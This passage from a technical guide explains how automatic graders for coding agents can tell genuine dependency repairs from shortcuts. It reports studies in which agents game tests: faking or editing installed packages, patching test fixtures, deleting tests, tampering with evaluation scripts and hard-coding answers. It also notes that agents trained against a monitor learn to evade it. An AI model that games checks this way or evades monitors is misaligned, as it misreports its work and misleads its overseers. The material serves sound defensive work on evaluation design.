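The reviewer should still repeat the clean run, because agents sometimes report success while tests are failing. The reviewer should spend the remaining time on what the agent left unchecked. For example, if `sorter` runs for weeks without a restart, somebody should measure its memory use before Thursday.

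## How automatic graders can separate repairs from shortcuts

A reviewer can spend an hour on one pull request, but a benchmark or training run may produce thousands of attempts, so a program has to check them. The program's designer usually writes the task too and, unlike the reviewer, can decide beforehand which library changes the task permits.

### Where to run the tests

The designer's main choice is which libraries the tests will load. The grader can run the tests in the environment the agent left behind, build a new one from the agent's manifest and lockfile, or apply the agent's code changes to a fixed environment that the designer prepared.

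Suppose several agents attempt the failure in `sorter` that began when `langguess` 2.0.0 started returning `en-GB`. Their results depend on that choice:

| Agent's change | Environment the agent left | Rebuilt from manifest and lockfile | Fixed, with langguess 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds rules for `en-GB` to `sorter` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Limits `langguess` to `<2` in the manifest and lockfile | Pass | Pass | Fail |
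| Edits the installed copy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Patches `to_code` in `tests/conftest.py` | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A grader that uses the environment the agent left accepts all four changes. Matter found that the set-up agents Repo2Run and SetupX mostly recorded success even when they had faked a missing package. Repo2Run only asks pytest to import the test files and list the tests, without running them. In SetupX, one model runs the tests during the set-up, a second looks for faults afterwards, and a third decides whether those faults are real. These checks still missed most of the faked packages. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this attack, in which agents replace a standard package in their container with a fake one that raises their score.

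The agent's own environment is sometimes still the right one to grade. If the task is to set up a machine, that environment is what the agent was asked to produce. A legitimate repair may also depend on a system library or a running database that a Python manifest can't list, and a grader that rebuilds the environment from the manifest would reject that repair.

Rebuilding the environment removes edits to installed files and anything else the agent didn't commit, but only if the rebuild starts from the project's files rather than a record of what the agent did. Repo2Run turns the agent's successful commands into a recipe for a new container, so if one of those commands wrote a fake package, the new container will contain it too. Rerunning the install command in the agent's old container isn't enough either, because the package manager may leave an edited library in place. If the project has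 no lockfile, the grader should also hide releases published after the agent finished, because a newer library version can make a sound repair fail.

Grading in a fixed environment is the strictest option. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images: one image shared by all tasks, about 60 with different Python environments, and one for each task with its specific libraries. SWE-bench then applies the agent's patch and runs the project's tests. If the grader doesn't reinstall the libraries, changing a version in the manifest has no effect.

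That stops an agent from passing by downgrading, but it also rejects a justified pin. When the developers of `sorter` only wanted to release on Thursday, limiting `langguess` to versions below 2 was the right fix, but it would earn no credit in an environment fixed at 2.0.0. The designer can also make the opposite mistake of including 1.5.2 in the image when the task is to upgrade, which lets an agent pass without doing anything.

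The limit in the manifest is a repair if the task is to release on Thursday, but a shortcut if the task is to support 2.0.0. Each environment gives the same result under both tasks, so test results alone can't show which it is. The tests pass in every environment with the patch in `conftest.py`, so the grader also has to restore the original test set-up or use its own.

### Checking that a task requires the upgrade

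If the task is to move to a new version, the designer needs tests that an agent can't pass on the old one. Luo and colleagues check this for every task in DEPBENCH. They split the original pull request into three patches and combine them in different ways:

- *b* is the project before the upgrade.
- *m* is the change to the manifest and lockfile.
- *c* is the developers' repair of the code.
- *t* is the change to the tests, which the agent never sees.

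The symbol ⊕ means applying a patch, and Ω means running the task's install, build and test commands. A task enters the benchmark only if all four of these conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Omega(b) &= \text{pass} \\
\Omega(b \oplus m \oplus t) &= \text{fail} \\
\Omega(b \oplus m \oplus c \oplus t) &= \text{pass} \\
\Omega(b \oplus c \oplus t) &= \text{fail}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the js-wacz task, the upgrade of glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 replaces `glob.sync()` with `globSync()`. The project's code uses the function to find files, and one of its tests uses it to count the files it expects:

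| State | glob | Code calls | Test calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 8.1.0 | `glob.sync()` | `glob.sync()` | Pass |
| *b ⊕ m ⊕ t* | 10.3.3 | `glob.sync()` | `globSync()` | Fail |
| *b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t* | 10.3.3 | `globSync()` | `globSync()` | Pass |
| *b ⊕ c ⊕ t* | 8.1.0 | `globSync()` | `globSync()` | Fail |

The first state confirms that the project worked before the upgrade. The second shows that the upgrade causes a failure, and the third shows that the developers' repair fixes it. In the fourth, the repaired code calls a function that version 8.1.0 doesn't have, so the repair can't pass without the upgrade.

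An agent that keeps 8.1.0 and leaves the code alone fails too, because the hidden test itself needs `globSync()`. But the four conditions don't guarantee this in every task. They never try the old code and the old library with the new tests, which is the state *b ⊕ t*. If the hidden test in js-wacz didn't use glob, all four conditions would still hold, and an agent could pass by doing nothing. Luo and colleagues say that they also audited whether the hidden tests distinguish a repair from no change. A designer could make this automatic with a fifth condition:

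$$\Omega(b \oplus t) = \text{fail}$$

The grader should also check the installed version. Otherwise an agent could stay on 8.1.0 and commit a patch file that adds `globSync()` to it.

The fourth condition also excludes some real upgrades, because it removes any task whose repair works with both versions. One example is the upgrade of scikit-learn from 0.21.3 to 0.22 in `sorter`. If the developers repair it with `SVC(gamma="auto")`, the code gives the old categories under either version, so the task fails the fourth condition. If they save the new categories instead, the tests already pass in the second state, where they are supposed to fail. Both repairs exclude the upgrade, although a good benchmark should include silent changes like this one.

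Only 4.4% of the candidate pull requests made it into DEPBENCH. Each had to meet the four conditions and have a working Docker environment. The result is a benchmark of upgrades that force a change in the code, so an agent's score on it may not carry over to upgrades that don't.

Hidden tests can also check for changes that the task doesn't ask for. Luo and colleagues mention projects that raise their own version number in the same pull request as the upgrade. If a hidden test expects the new number, an agent can adapt the code correctly and still fail. Such a task can meet all four conditions because the developers' patches contain the new number, so somebody has to read the hidden tests to find the problem.

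### Removing forbidden edits or blocking them

A task may instead give the agent new libraries and ask it to change only the code. Lin and colleagues enforce this restriction in RepoRescue with three rules, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

The first rule is that no test may fail and the number of passing tests must stay within 5% of the original. `sorter` has 120 tests, so at least 114 would have to pass. This catches an agent that deletes half the suite, but an agent that deleted only the three failing tests would still have 117 and satisfy the rule. The count also depends on reading the test output correctly. When Lin and colleagues audited their logs, 6 of the 436 passing runs contained a message that no tests had run.

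The second rule deals with those three deleted tests. After the run, the grader removes the agent's edits to test files and reruns the original suite. This is easy to automate, but it rejects sound work. If the old tests import a module that no longer exists, an agent can adapt the code and the tests correctly and still fail once the grader restores the old tests. Most of the removed edits in RepoRescue were plausible adaptations of this kind.

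The third rule blocks forbidden edits during the run, so the agent can still try something else. This is why Kimi K2.5 repaired many more projects when the grader blocked its test edits than when it removed them afterwards. The blocked run is the fairer measure of what Kimi can repair, while the run that lets every edit through shows what Kimi does when only an instruction forbids test edits.

Both methods also work for libraries. After the run, the grader can restore the original manifest and lockfile and test the code in an untouched copy of the environment. During the run, it can block install commands and make the installed files read-only. Lin and colleagues don't list edits to installed files among the actions they blocked, so a designer should block those edits too.

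Blocking also changes which repairs agents write. Lin and colleagues point out that keeping the old tests favours compatibility shims over a deeper redesign, because the old tests still call the old interface. That suits an abandoned library whose users can't change their code. In a project under active development, the grader would reward code the maintainers may not want.

### Monitoring the agent's actions

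Final files don't always show how an agent got its result, so some graders also read the record of its commands. The Qwen team at Alibaba studied this in June 2026. For *The Verification Horizon*, an automated reviewer sorted attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo into seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
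| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing the test system or execution environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix online or in other outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fetching the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

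The Qwen team counts dependency pins in the group with 8.25% but doesn't report them separately. Its only worked example for that group is a marker that skips browser tests on certain versions of the Qt toolkit. There, the team warns that graders must distinguish such changes from legitimate compatibility measures, which is the hard part, but it gives no procedure for doing so.

The Qwen team then trained the model with a monitor that looked for suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found one. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

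| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, but flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall, but nearly all its passes were clean. If the monitor was right about what it flagged, that is a good trade. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that had learned to avoid the patterns it flagged would also look clean. The patterns the Qwen team describes also concern looking up answers, such as opening the original pull request. The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could control version pinning.

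Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They penalised it whenever a larger model, used as a judge, flagged an answer as cheating. Most training runs still ended in cheating. Among the cheating answers, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss answers that had one. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training.

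For library changes, this suggests that a grader shouldn't rely on the comment beside a pin to decide whether to accept it. Under enough training pressure, an agent could learn to write "2.0.0 breaks the parser" next to every pin. The grader can instead install 2.0.0 and check whether the parser breaks. The Qwen team's precaution also seems sensible. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new tricks, and the researchers updated the monitor.

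The monitor should also check files that change how Python runs. The pipeline behind *FrogNano* counts it as cheating when an agent uses `sitecustomize.py` or `.pth` files (both read by Python at start-up) or pytest's settings to alter test selection, collection or assertions. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, gives its highest severity rating to confirmed tampering with the test system, such as monkeypatching the code that compares results. Its rubric uses signs of intent in the agent's record only as supporting evidence. That is a good rule for library changes too, because an agent that writes "let me just make the test pass" may still make a sound change.

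### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting shortcuts on the same 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent received a folder containing the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them, and could edit everything in it. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), recorded any edits to the test files, and asked AI models to judge the final solutions. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

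| Method | Correctly found | Wrongly accused | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 10 of the 14 solutions that passed only the visible tests | 4 honest attempts: three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case | Three partial solutions by Claude Code that passed every test |
| File checks | One edited test script | Five deletions of test files, all by Gemini CLI after the tests had passed | Every answer hard-coded in the solution |
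| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 cases of reward hacking | 3 solutions out of 308 | 2 cases of reward hacking |

The first row covers both reward hacking and partial solutions, such as a program that solves small cases properly and prints 0 for large ones. In the second row, even the correct finding is debatable, because Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution was right and also passed with the original script. It also deleted test files, which was undesirable but didn't improve its score.

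The judge did best here, but contest problems are short and use almost no third-party libraries. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the projects are much larger. A judge of library changes would also need to see at least the task, the lockfile diff and the release notes, in addition to the final code.

Held-out tests catch downgrades less reliably than they catch hard-coded answers. A program with hard-coded answers to the visible tests usually fails new ones, but a program running on the old library has the old behaviour everywhere, so it will pass any number of hidden tests written for that behaviour. To catch a downgrade, the hidden tests have to check something that only the target version does, as they do in the glob task.

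File checks transfer well between projects because a grader can compare the lockfile and the installed files with the originals in seconds, without understanding the code. But the comparison only shows that something changed. Treating every difference as cheating would penalize attempts that pin a version for a good reason along with those that edit the library, so the grader should use the comparison to choose which attempts to examine more closely.

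### Recomputing the score from untouched code

Some tasks ask the agent to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy, and the agent may be able to edit the program that computes it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) used three such machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and recognising the sentiment of sentences. They kept an untouched copy of the evaluation code outside the agent's folder and compared its result with the score the agent reported.

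Tampering succeeded in about 50% of runs when the score came from the agents' own evaluation script. Agents still tried to tamper when the score came from an untouched copy of the script, but they never succeeded. The median run took 25–31% longer, compared with about 2% longer in control runs where no agent changed anything.

The 50% rate needs some caution because Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt and used two small, old models. They also ran two agent designs equally often, so the rate may mean only that one design usually edited the script and the other seldom did. The defence is more convincing than the rate because it doesn't depend on how often agents tamper or why.

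Recomputing the score with an untouched script isn't enough if the script loads a library that the agent has changed. Suppose the script calls scikit-learn's accuracy function, and the agent has edited that function in `.venv` to return 0.99. The recomputed score will also be 0.99, whatever the true accuracy. Atinafu and Cohen leave checks on libraries to future work. Until someone builds them, the grader can run the evaluation in its own environment and take only the predictions from the agent's environment.

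### When the grader punishes a repair

Mistaking a repair for a shortcut does as much harm as missing a shortcut. On a benchmark, the mistake makes a capable agent look dishonest. In training, it teaches the model to avoid a good repair. The model may then do the same in real projects, where it might leave a faulty release installed because it always lost points for pinning.

Wrong accusations can easily outnumber correct ones, because most attempts are honest. Gabor and colleagues quote figures from METR's study of GPT-5, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. The model judge there missed 16.7% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. If those rates apply to all 789 runs, the judge caught 15 cheating runs and accused about 35 honest ones:

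$$\frac{0.046 \times 771}{15 + 0.046 \times 771} \approx 0.70$$

About 70% of the runs the grader flagged were honest, even though it correctly cleared more than 95% of honest runs. A person could check every flagged run in an afternoon, but if the grader subtracts reward automatically, most of the penalties go to honest runs.

Broad definitions make this worse. The Qwen team's reviewer counts commands such as `git log` as possible evidence that an agent searched the project's history for the fix. But developers use `git log` every day, and comparing the lockfile with earlier versions is one of the first steps in diagnosing a library failure, so an agent that diagnosed the failure properly could be counted among the 21.11%.

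Agents can also appear to cheat because a task is faulty. Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One problem called for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for the input 1 its test accepted only 20250126 and 1, although many other pairs were correct. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 44.4% of attempts on these nine problems, compared with 0.7% on the clear ones. The difference is large, although nine problems is a small sample. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent should do when it can pass only by guessing the answer the designer chose.

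The Qwen team looks for such faults before training starts. In one of its examples, the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require a new operator. In another, the test requires a misspelled message. An AI judge explores each project and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The judge makes mistakes, especially about whether the tests match, but filtering tasks this way improved later results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Tasks that no attempt solved were faulty much more often than the rest. Designers should therefore read the tasks that every agent fails, such as the 65 in DEPBENCH, before concluding that agents can't do them.

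A designer can avoid many of the remaining wrong accusations in four ways:

- **State the rule in the task.** If the agent may not change library versions, it should know that. Otherwise it hasn't broken a rule by adding a pin.
- **Allow an uncertain result.** In the control runs by Atinafu and Cohen, the reported and recomputed scores differed in 11 of the 240 runs without any safeguards, although nobody had tampered. They labelled these runs inconclusive and so made no false accusation. In training, the grader can leave such attempts out instead of penalising them.
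- **Keep separate faults separate.** FrogNano's pipeline records an unsupported claim that the tests pass, but doesn't count it as reward hacking. An agent that runs out of time hasn't cheated either.
- **Give credit for a correct refusal.** Some tasks have no permitted solution. If an honest report earns nothing and a faked library sometimes earns full marks, training will favour the fake.

### Choosing a grader for the task

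These methods fit different tasks:

| Task | Where to run the tests | Most useful checks | How to treat library changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to a named version | An environment rebuilt from the agent's manifest and lockfile | Hidden tests that fail on the old version, and a check of the installed version | Require the named version, and allow other changes it needs |
| Adapt the code to new libraries | A fixed environment with those libraries | Blocking of forbidden edits, and a count of the tests that ran | Forbid them, and say so in the task |
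| Make failing tests pass, with no rule about libraries | A rebuilt environment, then a second run with the original versions | Release notes, security advisories and a model judge | Accept a justified pin, and send doubtful ones to a person |
| Fix a bug unrelated to libraries | A fixed environment | Held-out tests, and the original test set-up | Rebuild and compare if a repair fails only because the grader ignored its pin |
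| Set up a project on a machine | The environment the agent left | A comparison of installed packages with published copies | Accept real packages, and give credit for reporting that one is unavailable |
| Improve a measured score | A separate environment for the evaluation | Recomputing the score from untouched code | Allow them for the agent's program, but not for the evaluation |

The third task is the hardest to grade automatically and the one developers set most often. The two runs show whether passing the tests depends on the library change. If the code passes with both the original and the agent's versions, the change wasn't needed, and the grader only has to check that it does no harm. If the code passes only with the agent's versions, the grader has to find out whether the change is justified. For `sorter`, the grader would look up why `langguess` 2.0.0 returns `en-GB` and whether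 the task lets the developers delay supporting it.

Before relying on any of these graders, the designer should test it on attempts whose correct result is known. Matter's impossible projects can supply shortcuts, since no honest attempt can pass them. For honest repairs, the designer can use changes that maintainers have merged, such as the fixes in RepoRescue, which provide many examples of dependency changes. If the grader rejects many of these changes where the task allows them, it needs correcting before anyone uses its scores to judge or train an agent.
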